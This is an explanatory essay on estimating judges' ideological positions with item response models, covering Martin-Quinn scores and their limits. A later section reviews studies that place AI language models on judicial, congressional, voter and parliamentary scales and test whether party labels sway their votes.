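If β were only 0.2 and the cut-point stayed the same, the chance would be 41% at θ = −1 and 56% at θ = 1, so a vote in that case would reveal little about a judge's ideology.

Researchers see only the votes, so they have to estimate the judges' ideal points and the values of α and β for each case. If they knew either set, they could estimate the other by regression. A computer therefore starts with arbitrary values and alternates between estimating each set from the other, many thousands of times. The spread of the resulting values shows how uncertain each estimate is.

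This method does not require anyone to label a ruling liberal or conservative. In *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Martin and Quinn (2002) recorded only whether each justice voted to reverse or affirm the lower court. If reversal was the liberal outcome in a case, the estimate of β for that case is negative. This avoids the dispute over whether *Western Alfalfa* was a search case or a pollution case, because the model uses only who voted with whom. But the researcher must then decide what the scale measures, usually by looking at which justices are at each end.

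### Letting judges change their views

Martin and Quinn applied the model to the Supreme Court's divided cases from the 1953 to 1999 terms, in which 29 justices took part. Earlier models had mostly given each justice one ideal point for life. Estimating every term separately would go too far the other way, because it would treat a justice's views last year as irrelevant to this year's. Martin and Quinn chose a middle course called a random walk:

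θ this term = θ last term + a random step

The step averages zero, and for nearly all the justices they set its variance to 0.1, which makes a typical step about 0.3. If the variance were zero, a justice's estimated position could never change, and a very large variance would mean estimating each term's position almost entirely from that term's votes. The estimate can still move a long way over a career. Harry Blackmun, whom President Nixon appointed, began well to the right of centre and retired well to the left. Marshall and Brennan also moved left, while Thomas moved right.

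The researchers chose the size of the step, and that choice might have created these trends. Martin and Quinn found that several justices still moved significantly when they cut the step's variance to 0.01, but the lines became fairly flat near 0.001. The data therefore support some movement, though its estimated size depends partly on the variance chosen. Researchers have since extended the Martin-Quinn scores back to the 1937 term, and the published files give a range of uncertainty for every justice in every term.

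### Why zero is not neutral

The votes do not determine the scale's origin, its unit or its direction. In the example above, a judge at θ = 1 had an 88% chance of a conservative vote because βθ − α was 1.2. Many other sets of numbers give the same result:

| Change to the scale | θ | β | α | βθ − α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Add 10 to every ideal point | 11 | 1.5 | 15.3 | 1.2 |
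| Double every ideal point | 2 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Swap left and right | −1 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Making these changes for all judges and cases at once does not alter any predicted vote, so every version of the scale fits any set of votes equally well. More data would not help to choose between them.

Researchers therefore have to anchor the scale. Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing the positions of two legislators, such as the liberal senator Ted Kennedy at −1 and the conservative senator Jesse Helms at +1. Researchers can instead give the whole group an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but this doesn't determine which end of the scale is left. Martin and Quinn instead built in the expectation that nine justices would begin near particular values, such as −3 for William Douglas and 2.5 for Antonin Scalia, and that the others would begin around zero.

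A judge's score gives a position relative to the other judges, on a scale whose zero point depends partly on the researchers' assumptions, so a score of zero is not evidence of neutrality. If the group's average defines zero, replacing three liberal judges with three conservatives will move an unchanged colleague's score to the left. In Martin and Quinn's version with fixed ideal points, Blackmun's score was −0.04, the closest to zero of any justice. That score does not show that he read the law correctly, or even that he was moderate by the standards of the public.

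### Why unanimous cases carry almost no information

Suppose all nine justices vote for the conservative outcome. The model can fit these votes with β = 0 and α = −4, which gives every justice a 99.997% chance of voting that way, wherever they are on the scale. Every ordering of the justices fits equally well, so the case does not help us choose between them.

Martin and Quinn therefore dropped unanimous cases. For such a case, α tends towards plus or minus infinity. Their starting assumptions would have pulled it back towards zero, which would have affected the ideal points and could have distorted the results. They also suspected that justices sometimes agree in order to protect the Court's standing, which a left–right model can't capture.

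Dropping unanimous cases is sensible for ordering the justices, but the scores then describe only their disagreements. A court that divides in all of its 40 cases would get the same scores as one that casts identical divided votes in 40 of its 400 cases. The second court, however, is unanimous 90% of the time. A bias that every justice shares could also produce unanimous rulings, which would be left out of the data.

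### Comparing scores across time and distance

Ho and Quinn (2010), in *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes*, defend ideal points as clear summaries of how justices' votes differ, even for readers who doubt the theory of distances on a line. They also list common mistakes, such as assuming that ideal points simply measure ideology, comparing them across distant periods, and treating the gaps between them as exact distances.

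Martin-Quinn scores are hard to compare across periods. According to *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices* (Lauderdale and Clark, 2012), the scores make the median justice in the term that began in October 1972 the most conservative between 1937 and 2009. In that term the Court legalised abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, by seven votes to two. The scores also give the Court of late 2005 its most liberal median since 1968, which few people who follow the Court would accept.

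This happens because the scale's origin is arbitrary. If every justice moves 0.5 to the right, βθ − α rises by 0.5β. It rises by the same amount if the justices stay where they are and every new case has an α that is 0.5β lower. The votes are identical whether the justices or the docket changed. Martin and Quinn in effect assume that the left–right mix of cases is stable over time, so a change in the docket can look like a change in the justices.

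Michael Bailey tried to solve this with "bridge" cases that raise the same issue at different times. For example, he could compare the justices who decided *Roe* with those who decided *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 abortion case. His scores show the Court becoming gradually more conservative after 1973, as most experts would expect. But Fischman and Law (2009), in *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?*, note that Bailey's scores never place Scalia or Thomas to the right of William Rehnquist in a year when they served together, which most experts would dispute. Bridge cases are a reasonable remedy, but researchers still need to check the results against other knowledge.

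Distances between scores are unreliable even within one term. In the 2006 term, the Martin-Quinn scores put Samuel Alito 2.85 from Clarence Thomas and 2.87 from David Souter, but Fischman and Law report that Alito agreed with Thomas in 71% of the divided cases and with Souter in 44%. The probabilities in the earlier table help explain this. Moving a justice from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a conservative vote from 38% to 88%, while moving one from 2 to 3 makes almost no difference. Unless many cases have cut-points far out on the scale, it is hard to tell a justice at 2 from one at 3 by their votes. Martin and Quinn's estimate for Douglas, the most liberal justice, was −6.7, with a 95% interval from −7.9 to −5.5, while the interval for Blackmun was only about 0.17 wide.

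### How well the measures predict votes

Fischman and Law compared three measures on 1,892 asylum appeals that a federal court of appeals, the Ninth Circuit, decided between 1992 and 2001. Two were proxies, the appointing party and the common-space scores. The third was Fischman's own model, which estimates each judge's leaning from the asylum votes and allows for judges' reluctance to dissent. For each measure, they calculated the chance that a judge would vote for the asylum seeker, taking the judge's colleagues into account, and ranked the results from least to most favourable:

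| Measure | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing party | 6% | 15% | 35% |
| Common-space score | 5% | 16% | 35% |
| Fischman's vote-based model | 1% | 11% | 57% |

The two proxies give almost the same answer, so the extra work of computing common-space scores added little here. The vote-based model finds a much wider range, which Fischman and Law attribute to errors in the proxies. A liberal Republican appointee who votes liberally is following her ideology, but a study that measures ideology by party will count her votes as evidence that ideology matters less.

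That explanation is plausible, but the comparison gives the vote-based model an advantage. It has 79 adjustable numbers, against three for each proxy, and it predicts the same votes it learned from. It also gives a separate estimate to any judge with at least ten asylum cases. Only 18% of all votes favoured the asylum seeker, so a typical judge with ten cases would vote against all ten asylum seekers about 14% of the time by chance. Some of the range from 1% to 57% may therefore be luck, and some may reflect views about asylum law that have little to do with left and right. The vote-based model may overstate the role of ideology, although the proxies probably understate it.

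For the Supreme Court, *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* reports a clearer ranking. Martin-Quinn scores predicted votes noticeably better than Segal-Cover scores, which did much better than the party of the appointing president. Some of the Martin-Quinn advantage is again circular, since those scores are calculated from votes. Researchers can avoid this by recalculating the scores without the cases they want to explain. Martin and Quinn have argued that this is not worth the effort for a single area of law, because it changes the scores very little.

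### When one line is not enough

Using a single score means assuming that a judge who is conservative on one issue is about equally conservative on others. Lauderdale and Clark tested this on 175 divided cases from October 1967 to May 1969. Hugo Black was the most conservative of the nine justices in the 91 cases about criminal procedure and civil rights, but the third most liberal in the other 84. The other justices kept roughly the same order in both groups. A single score for Black would have been misleading about both groups of cases.

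In a 2012 study, Lauderdale and Clark estimated a separate ordering of the Supreme Court justices for each case, giving more weight to other cases that were close in subject and time. These orderings predicted votes significantly better than a model in which views change only over time. The median justice also varied a great deal with the area of law. Anthony Kennedy was in the minority in nearly a third of the 18 five-to-four decisions in the 2009 term, although commentators in 2012 commonly called the Court the "Kennedy Court" because they considered him its median.

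Supporters of a single scale can reply that it works well overall. Martin and Quinn found that about 93% of cases from 1981 to 1985 fit on one dimension. *Computational geometry and the U.S. Supreme Court* (2018) notes that different methods put the nine justices in very similar left–right orders, which mostly match expert opinion. A second dimension is less reliable. In some work it seems to separate justices who stress legal rules from more pragmatic ones, but Lauderdale and Clark observe that three methods produced very different two-dimensional maps.

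These positions are compatible because nine voters can divide in only a limited number of ways, so a single scale can predict most votes even when the justices' views are more complicated. Lauderdale and Clark's *Scaling Politically Meaningful Dimensions Using Texts and Votes* uses the words of the Court's opinions to identify the issues in each case, since votes alone show only which justices side together. Its best-fitting models had 20 to 30 issue dimensions. A single score is therefore a fair summary of a justice's overall voting but a poor guide to how the justice votes on any particular issue.

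The basic model also assumes that the chance of a conservative vote keeps rising, or keeps falling, from one end of the scale to the other. In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery show how this assumption fails with the survey statement "I am fine with the current level of enforcement of U.S. immigration laws." Some people disagree because they want more enforcement and others because they want less, but a standard model treats their shared answer as a sign that they hold similar views.

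In *Adler v. Board of Education* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that barred members of subversive organisations from jobs in public schools. Justices Black and Douglas dissented because they thought the law violated the First Amendment. Justice Frankfurter dissented because he thought the Court should not have decided the case at all. Ho and Morse point out that the voting data record all three only as dissenters.

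Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use an *unfolding model*, in which support is highest at some point on the scale and falls on both sides. When justices at the two ends do not vote together, it gives nearly the same results as the standard model. *Dynamic Factor Models for Binary Data in Circular Spaces* (2023) instead places justices on a circle, where the two extremes can be next to each other.

The choice of model can matter for individual justices. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) extends the unfolding approach to justices who change over time and finds that it fits the Court from 1937 to 2021 better than the Martin-Quinn model. The two models rank the justices similarly, especially over the last 40 years. But Frankfurter and Robert Jackson, who are centrists in the Martin-Quinn scores for 1949 and 1950, are the two most conservative justices in the unfolding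 model. Jackson's placement may not require an unfolding model, since Ho and Morse also found him at the right-hand end after 1946 using a standard model of the votes from 1941 to 1953. The period and the starting assumptions may therefore matter as well.

Outside the United States, the main division among judges is often something other than left against right. Epstein and colleagues cite research on Norway's Supreme Court, where the justices disagreed about how far to defer to the government, and on the European Court of Human Rights, where the main division was between activism and restraint. Hanretty (2013), in *The decisions and ideal points of British Law Lords*, studied the Law Lords, who were the judges of Britain's highest court until 2009. A one-dimensional model of their votes did no better than one in which every judge had the same chance of voting with the majority. The one-dimensional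 model's scores showed how often each judge dissented, and Hanretty concluded that nobody should use them to describe the judges politically.

This does not prove that the Law Lords' politics never affected their rulings. When dissents are rare, a model that always predicts agreement is right most of the time, so it is hard to improve on. But the software will place the judges along a line whether or not politics separates them, so someone has to check what the line measures.

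### A partial judge and an impartial one with the same score

Even a good left–right scale can't show whether a judge would treat the other party the same way. In the four donation cases, Judge A always struck down the limit, Judge C always upheld it, and Judge B struck it down only when Republicans challenged it. With β = 4 in every case, the model can place A at 1, B at 0 and C at −1, and give the Republican challenges a cut-point of −0.5 and the Democratic challenges a cut-point of 0.5. Each of the twelve votes then has a predicted probability of at least 97.7%, and Judge B looks like a moderate who votes conservatively when the conservative side has the easier case.

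Suppose Judge B is replaced with an impartial Judge D, who strikes down limits on company donations and upholds limits on individual ones, whichever party is challenging them. The same numbers fit if the cut-point is −0.5 for the company cases and 0.5 for the individual cases. Judge D then has an ideal point of 0, the same as Judge B, who is partial.

Epstein and colleagues warn that researchers often treat party and ideology as interchangeable. They describe an early dispute over why, between 1837 and 1860, Whig justices more often favoured the North and Democratic justices the South. One scholar attributed the pattern to party loyalty, and another attributed it to the justices' attitudes. To separate party from ideology, Epstein and colleagues suggest studying cases in which a party's interest and its usual ideology diverge, such as when a left-wing government defends a conservative policy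 in court.

A researcher could also add party to the model:

P(conservative vote) = Φ(βθ − α + γr)

Here r is 1 if a conservative vote would help Republicans and −1 if it would help Democrats, and γ (gamma) is the judge's favouritism towards Republicans. But if every judge has the same γ, replacing α with α − γr and dropping the separate γr term gives the same probabilities. The votes can therefore show at most that some judges favour a party more than others do. A label swap avoids this problem because the case and its α stay the same while r changes from 1 to −1. For a given judge or model, βθ − α + γr then falls by 2γ, which is zero only if there is no favouritism.

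## AI models placed on the scales of justices and parties

Researchers can estimate an AI model's ideal point by treating it as one more judge. The model decides the same cases as the justices, researchers combine its answers with the justices' votes in one table, and software estimates all the positions together. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* does this for the US Supreme Court and uses similar methods to compare models with members of Congress and with voters. The study's researchers avoid the term "political bias" because neutrality has no agreed definition. They measure only the positions models express, and they say these depend on the role a prompt gives the model.

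### Forty models join the Supreme Court

The researchers collected 1,749 cases that the Court decided between 2006 and 2026. They told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, described the case, and asked for one of three answers, usually "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". The answers of 40 models and the votes of the 16 justices who served in those years make a table with 56 rows and 1,749 columns.

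They then fitted a one-dimensional item response model, with Antonin Scalia anchoring the conservative side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg the liberal side. These are some of the placements:

| Part of the scale | Justices | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative end | Scalia, Thomas, Alito | None |
| Moderately conservative | Roberts, Kennedy | None |
| Closer to the centre | Kavanaugh, Barrett, Gorsuch | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B, GPT 5.4 Mini |
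| Liberal end | Sotomayor, Kagan, Ginsburg, Breyer, Jackson, Souter, Stevens | Calme 3.3 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini and two small Llama models (3.1 8B and 3.2 1B), all further out than Jackson |

Every model in the published figure is to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. Taken at face value, these positions mean that no model would vote like a conservative justice and that a few would be more liberal than any justice of the past 20 years.

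Some of the justices' positions should make us cautious, though. The scale ranks Kennedy, whom commentators long considered the Court's median, as more conservative than Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett, which few people who follow the Court would accept. Kennedy retired in 2018 after little more than a year with Gorsuch, and he never served with Kavanaugh or Barrett, so the scale can compare him with them only indirectly. Part of that comparison runs through the models, which answered cases from the whole period.

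### What else the court scale may measure

The models supply most of the data. Forty models answering 1,749 cases could give 69,960 answers, while nine justices voting in the 1,444 cases with recorded votes give about 13,000 votes at most. The software fits the line that best explains all these answers and votes together, so the line could partly describe how models differ from one another or from people.

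A scale shared by AI models and justices must do more than separate models from people, because the justices line up on it roughly by party. But it could mix politics with something else, and unanimous cases are one way this could happen. Martin and Quinn dropped these cases as uninformative. Adding models brings the cases back into the analysis, since the models may split where the justices did not.

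Suppose the liberal justices are at −1, the conservative justices are at 1, and all nine vote for Side A. A few weak models pick Side B because they misunderstood the legal question. The item response model can fit this with β = 2 and a cut-point of −2:

| Position | Chance of choosing Side A |
|---|---|
| Conservative justice at 1 | almost 100% |
| Liberal justice at −1 | 97.7% |
| Weak model at −3 | 2.3% |

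The weak models fit best far to the left of every justice, even though their mistake was not political. If β were negative, they would fit equally well on the far right, so their answers in other cases would determine which end they are placed at. Nonpolitical mistakes may also explain the positions of the four most liberal models in the figure, which are all small. The supplement includes a two-dimensional version of the scale, but the researchers report no test of whether either version separates models from justices. A simple check would be to estimate each case's properties from the justices' votes alone and then place the models on the resulting scale.

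Another of their results suggests that the court scale captures little ideology. They coded each model's vote as 1 if it matched the usual vote of the Republican appointees and −1 if it matched that of the Democratic appointees. If a model sides with one group in a share p of cases, the variance of these numbers is 4p(1 − p). The median model's variance was 0.99, which means a split of about 55 to 45. The researchers conclude that the models' votes "scatter" on court cases because the political direction of a case is rarely obvious from its text. A model that votes this way could land near the centre of the scale without holding moderate views.

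Of the cases, 305 (17%) have no individual justices' votes. These are mostly unsigned orders, summary rulings and decisions about whether to hear a case. They can't show whether a model is closer to Scalia or to Ginsburg, but they affect how far apart the models are. The researchers disclose the number but do not show the scale without these cases. Some of the rulings may also have been in the models' training data, so an answer could reflect memorization instead of judgement.

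The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, helps test whether noise could be mistaken for ideology. The researchers changed the order of the answer options and measured how well each model's answers agreed across the different orders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Llama 3.2 1B scored −0.01 and 0.17 on two sets of survey questions and −0.10 on bills in Congress, but 0.96 on court cases. Answer order alone therefore does not explain its extreme position among the justices.

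That doesn't make the position political. The researchers' example of reordering moves the option names around. If the parties in each court case kept their labels, a model biased toward the words "Side A" would still have passed. Swapping which party is Side A would be a better test.

The evidence of noise is much stronger for Congress. Llama 3.2 1B appears among the most liberal models on the main congressional map, but a separate analysis in the supplement, which measures agreement with each party in a single Congress, places it among the most Republican-leaning. Such opposite results would be expected from answers with little political content. The researchers keep this model on the court scale but exclude it and three others from their issue-by-issue tables because of refusals, instability or sensitivity to answer order.

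### Models that would rather not say

The court figure also leaves out eight models that answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases. This is reasonable, since their positions on the scale would be based on few answers. But these may be the models most inclined to stay neutral, so the figure over-represents models that pick a side.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* deals with this problem by fitting two item response models. One estimates how likely an AI model is to decline a question, and the other estimates its left–right lean from the answers it does give. The researchers wrote 105 statements about economic and social issues and let each AI model respond freely. Another AI model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". For comparison, the researchers trained left-wing and right-wing versions of both AI models they tested.

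| Version | ChatGPT 3.5 declined | Llama 3.2 1B declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Left-wing | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Right-wing | 1.7% | 12.6% |

When the original models did answer, their scores fell between those of their left-wing and right-wing versions. The researchers conclude that earlier studies exaggerated the bias of such models by forcing them to choose.

The first half of this is convincing. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the most "liberal" judges on the court scale, declined more than half of the statements when allowed to. The evidence on political lean is weaker. ChatGPT 3.5 answered only about 8 of the 105 statements in a typical run, and those few may not resemble the rest. A model could also score between two deliberately extreme versions and still be well to the left or right of most voters. The study was a pilot on two models that are now very old, so its main value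 is the method. Applying that method to the court cases would mean treating "Neither" as a separate result.

### Other roles, other positions

Some models' political positions shift a lot when they are assigned a different role. For the comparison with Congress, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* used 1,221 bills and the votes of 1,327 members since 2007, and prompted each model to vote as a member of the House of Representatives. On the main party dimension, the models' positions covered nearly the whole range between the Democrats and the Republicans.

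The researchers also report that models are very liberal on a second dimension, which they associate with civil rights. Their description is hard to follow because they call the upper end of this dimension conservative but place most models above the Republicans. It would be unwise to rely on this result until they clarify the description.

To compare the models with voters, the researchers took 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans and told each model to answer as a US voter. They combined the answers into one score, on which strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about 4.2. Every model scored below zero. GPT-4o was more liberal than the average strong Democrat, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, among the most conservative models, was only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

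GLM 5 Turbo's political position varied widely with the role it was given. It was among the most centrist models on the court scale and among the most conservative on the congressional scale, but as a voter it was more liberal than the average strong Democrat. Missing answers may explain part of this variation. When the researchers reworded the voter prompt, only 19% of questions got a clear answer from GLM 5 Turbo under both wordings. When they stopped asking it to pretend to be a voter, none got a clear answer.

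Most models were steadier than that. For 33 models that usually took a stance, the researchers compared the original survey answers with answers to other wordings. Average agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.77 when they reworded the instruction, 0.72 when they dropped the role and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer as an AI. So the role-play does not create the liberal lean on the survey. These checks covered only survey questions, so they don't show how stable the court placements are.

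The liberal lean was smaller when models could write freely. The researchers gave five recent models the opening questions from the 1,019 WildChat conversations and had three AI judges label the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were 80% neutral, 18% liberal and 3% conservative. Mistral Large 3 had the largest gap between liberal answers (30%) and conservative ones (6%). The judges often disagreed about individual answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but all five models leaned liberal overall. A survey that accepts only "support" or "oppose" can't show how often a model would have answered neutrally.

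### Strong positions behind a moderate average

A model's average can also hide large differences between issues. The scores below come from the same 2022 survey, rescaled for each issue so that the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1:

| | Healthcare | Gun control | Immigration | Abortion | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
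| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.21 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 | −0.21 | 1.05 | 0.50 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Mistral Large | −0.21 | 0.06 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.34 | −0.52 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and slightly to the right of strong Republicans on gun control. Averaging the two positions would make the model look moderate, which would mislead anyone who wanted to know how it answers questions about guns. GPT-4o, by contrast, is close to strong Democrats or to their left on all five issues.

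Each score depends on only a few questions. The survey had four on immigration, and many models score exactly 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94 on that issue. One different answer can probably move a model's score about half the distance between the two parties' strong supporters. The general finding that positions vary by issue is therefore more reliable than any single number in the table.

The researchers compare models to moderate voters, whose strong views on different issues cancel out, but their figures only partly support this comparison. They coded conservative answers as 1 and liberal answers as −1 and calculated each respondent's variance, which would be 1 for an even mix. The median voter scored 0.79, strong partisans averaged 0.61, and the models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 18% conservative answers. Across all models and issues, roughly half of the positions were more liberal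 than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Despite some conservative exceptions, most models answered this survey more like consistent Democrats than like moderates.

### Before and after instruction tuning

A *base model* is a language model before its developer trains it to answer requests, a step called instruction tuning. To test whether this step produces the liberal lean, the researchers gave the survey to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They ran each version ten times, reversing the answer options in half of the runs.

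| Model | Conservative answers, base version | Conservative answers, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 20% |

All three models moved left and ended up close to the average strong Democrat. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning introduces or greatly amplifies the leftward lean.

The base models may instead have had a lean but not expressed it clearly, because nobody had trained them to answer questions. Qwen's base version gave almost equal numbers of liberal and conservative answers, which could mean balanced views or no views at all. Most of its answers stayed the same when the options were reversed, so it was not just picking the first one. But Llama 3.1 70B, by far the largest of the three, was already between the average weak Democrat and the average strong Democrat before instruction tuning.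 The experiment shows that tuning changes the answers users get, but three model families are too few to show how much of the lean was already present in the base models.

### Motions from three parliaments

Joint scaling lets the models influence the scale that measures them. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, avoid this by building the scale from political parties alone. They collected parliamentary motions and the parties' votes on them:

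| Country | Motions | Parties | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 15 | 2022–2024 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 9 | 2018–2024 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 10 | 2016–2025 |

They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and asked each model to vote for or against the remaining text. For Spain, where parties can abstain, the models could also abstain.

Chen and colleagues turned votes into positions using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. One of its scales runs from left to right on economics, and the other from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The researchers used a regression method called partial least squares to find the combinations of votes that best track the experts' ratings. As a check, they predicted each party's ratings from the other parties' data and accounted for at least 81% of the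 variation. They then applied the regression formula to the AI models' votes.

The models scored centre-left on economics, with some differences between countries. In Norway they were close to the progressive parties on both the economic and cultural scales. In the Netherlands they were much more traditional than the progressive parties on cultural issues, scoring about 5 to 6 where those parties scored 1 to 2. In all three countries, the models' votes matched those of left-wing parties most often and those of right-wing parties least often.

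The formula is fitted to at most 15 parties, so it may be unreliable for models that vote unlike any of them. In Spain, the models formed an almost straight diagonal line across the map. They may differ in ideology along that line, or in something simpler, such as how readily each votes "for". Parties also vote partly based on whether they are in government or opposition, and models have no such reason to support or reject a motion.

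### The same motion from a different party

Chen and colleagues also ran a label swap. They told the model that a motion came from a particular party, kept its text the same, and repeated this for every party in the parliament. For each party x, their index is

100 × the average of [R(motion from x) − R(motion with no party named)]

R is 1 if the model votes for the motion and 0 if it votes against. An index of −10 means that naming the party cut the model's support by 10 percentage points.

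Most of the models supported a motion less when it came from a right-wing party. The pattern was clearest for Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o mini showed a strong negative effect for right-wing parties in all three countries. GPT-3.5 Turbo reacted most strongly to two far-right parties, the Dutch PVV and the Spanish Vox. Effects in favour of a party were weaker and less consistent.

Voting differently on the same motion when the party's name changes is much better evidence of partiality than a model's position on a political map. A model might vote against most right-wing motions because it disagrees with them, but that can't explain why its vote changes when the text doesn't. The party's name might still help the model interpret a vague motion. For example, a call to "review" asylum rules may mean one thing from a green party and another from a nationalist one. This explanation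 is weaker for motions that ask for something specific, so it would help to report those separately.

The exceptions show why parties should be compared with one another as well as with the version that names no party. Mistral 7B became less supportive of motions from nearly every Norwegian party, which looks more like a reaction to any party's name than favouritism. Llama 2 7B became more supportive of many parties, including most of those in Spain. Subtracting one party's index from another's removes an effect that both share. The index can also hide changes that cancel out. If adding a party's name changed 300 votes from "for" to "against" and another 300 from "against" to "for", the index would be zero.

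All the models in this study are old, small or both. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The smaller models changed some of their votes when the researchers rephrased the prompt, although the overall political pattern stayed the same. The experiment shows that party names can sway a language model, but researchers would need to repeat it with current models to find out whether party names sway them too.

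### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with requests that resemble ordinary use. They combined 107 Swedish policy proposals with 77 writing tasks adapted from *IssueBench*, such as speeches and opinion pieces. As in *IssueBench*, each request came in neutral, positive and negative versions. Six models produced 148,302 responses in the summer before Sweden's September 2026 election.

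Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each text on a scale from 2 (purely in favour of the proposal) through 0 (neutral) to −2 (purely against). The researchers averaged the scores from the neutral requests for each proposal and compared these averages with the eight parliamentary parties' answers to 97 of the proposals, which came from popular online voting guides.

The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release about the study, presents the result as evidence that every model except Grok is moderate.

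A model can be closest to a party without agreeing with it. The voting guides coded each party's answer as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no neutral option. A model that always wrote neutral text would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be 1 wherever the party gave a mild answer and 2 wherever it gave a strong one. It would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, even if it never agreed with that party. This matters most for OpenAI's model, which wrote mainly neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals. A score near zero can also come from strong texts for and against a proposal that cancel out.

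The neutral requests may not have been entirely neutral either. One was for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument in favour. Such wording could explain why no model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals.

Comparing the models with one another avoids much of this problem, because they all received the same requests:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
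|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |

The other five models wrote in favour of both a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Supporting both makes little sense politically, but it is easy to explain if the requests encouraged support for any proposal. Grok was more conservative on both issues, opposing a third legal gender and supporting repeal more strongly than the other models did. A general tendency to agree can't produce that pattern, so this is good evidence that Grok's position on these issues differs from the other models'.

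Two limits apply to all of these results. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking Gemini's classifications against human ones. They also sent each request on its own, whereas real users often have a history with a chatbot that could affect its answers.

### What a placement supports

A placement supports statements such as "when asked to answer a survey as a US voter, GPT-4o gave more liberal answers than the average strong Democrat". GLM 5 Turbo's results show why such statements need to name the role, the questions and the comparison group, as this one does. Placements on the court scale support weaker claims, because it is unclear how much of each model's position is political.

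These placements don't show how a model would treat a Republican and a Democrat who asked for the same help. Among the studies here, only the party-name experiment tests this directly. Two models at the same point on a scale, like Judges B and D, could react very differently when the party name changes.

A model's position also poorly predicts its influence on users. In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* used these placements to pick the most liberal and most conservative models on each of four topics. Some participants then discussed a policy proposal with one of these models for three minutes. When the models were not told to argue for a side, participants showed no detectable movement towards the model's position, with an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points. Telling the models to argue for a side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

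## Random assignment of judges and panels

A judge's voting record depends on the cases as well as the judge. If one judge grants 70% of asylum claims and another grants 40%, the first may be more generous or may have received stronger claims. *Random assignment* of cases rules out the second explanation because each judge should, in the long run, receive about the same mix of strong and weak claims, and of Democratic and Republican litigants. It also balances features that nobody recorded, which the statistical controls in the free-speech study could not do.

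*Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (Mahari and Lera, 2024) describes how the federal district court in Minnesota assigns judges at random. The court's software keeps a virtual deck of cards with the names of the available judges and draws one for each new case. Only judges in the same deck are comparable, because a judge in another state or decade gets a different mix of cases.

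### What a gap between two judges can show

Suppose Judge A grants 70% of randomly assigned cases and Judge B grants 40%. With enough cases, we can conclude that sending a case to A instead of B raises its chance of success by 30 percentage points on average. The judges could disagree about more than 30% of cases, but we can't tell how many because no case went to both of them.

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out what does follow. Let q be the share of cases that both judges would grant. Only A would grant 70% − q, and only B would grant 40% − q, so they disagree on 110% − 2q. The overlap q can't be more than 40%, because B grants no more than that. It can't be less than 10% either, because 70% and 40% add up to 110%. The judges therefore disagree on between 30% and 90% of cases:

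| | Both grant | Only A grants | Only B grants | Neither grants | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible overlap | 40% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Unrelated decisions | 28% | 42% | 12% | 18% | 54% |
| Smallest possible overlap | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 90% |

For any two grant rates a and b, the general rule is

|a − b| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of (a + b) and (2 − a − b)

The Supreme Court offers a check, because all the justices hear the same cases. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas cast liberal votes 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. These rates alone show only that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases. Fischman reports that the actual figure was 41%, near the bottom of the range. It was above the minimum because in 4% of cases Thomas cast the liberal vote and Ginsburg the conservative one.

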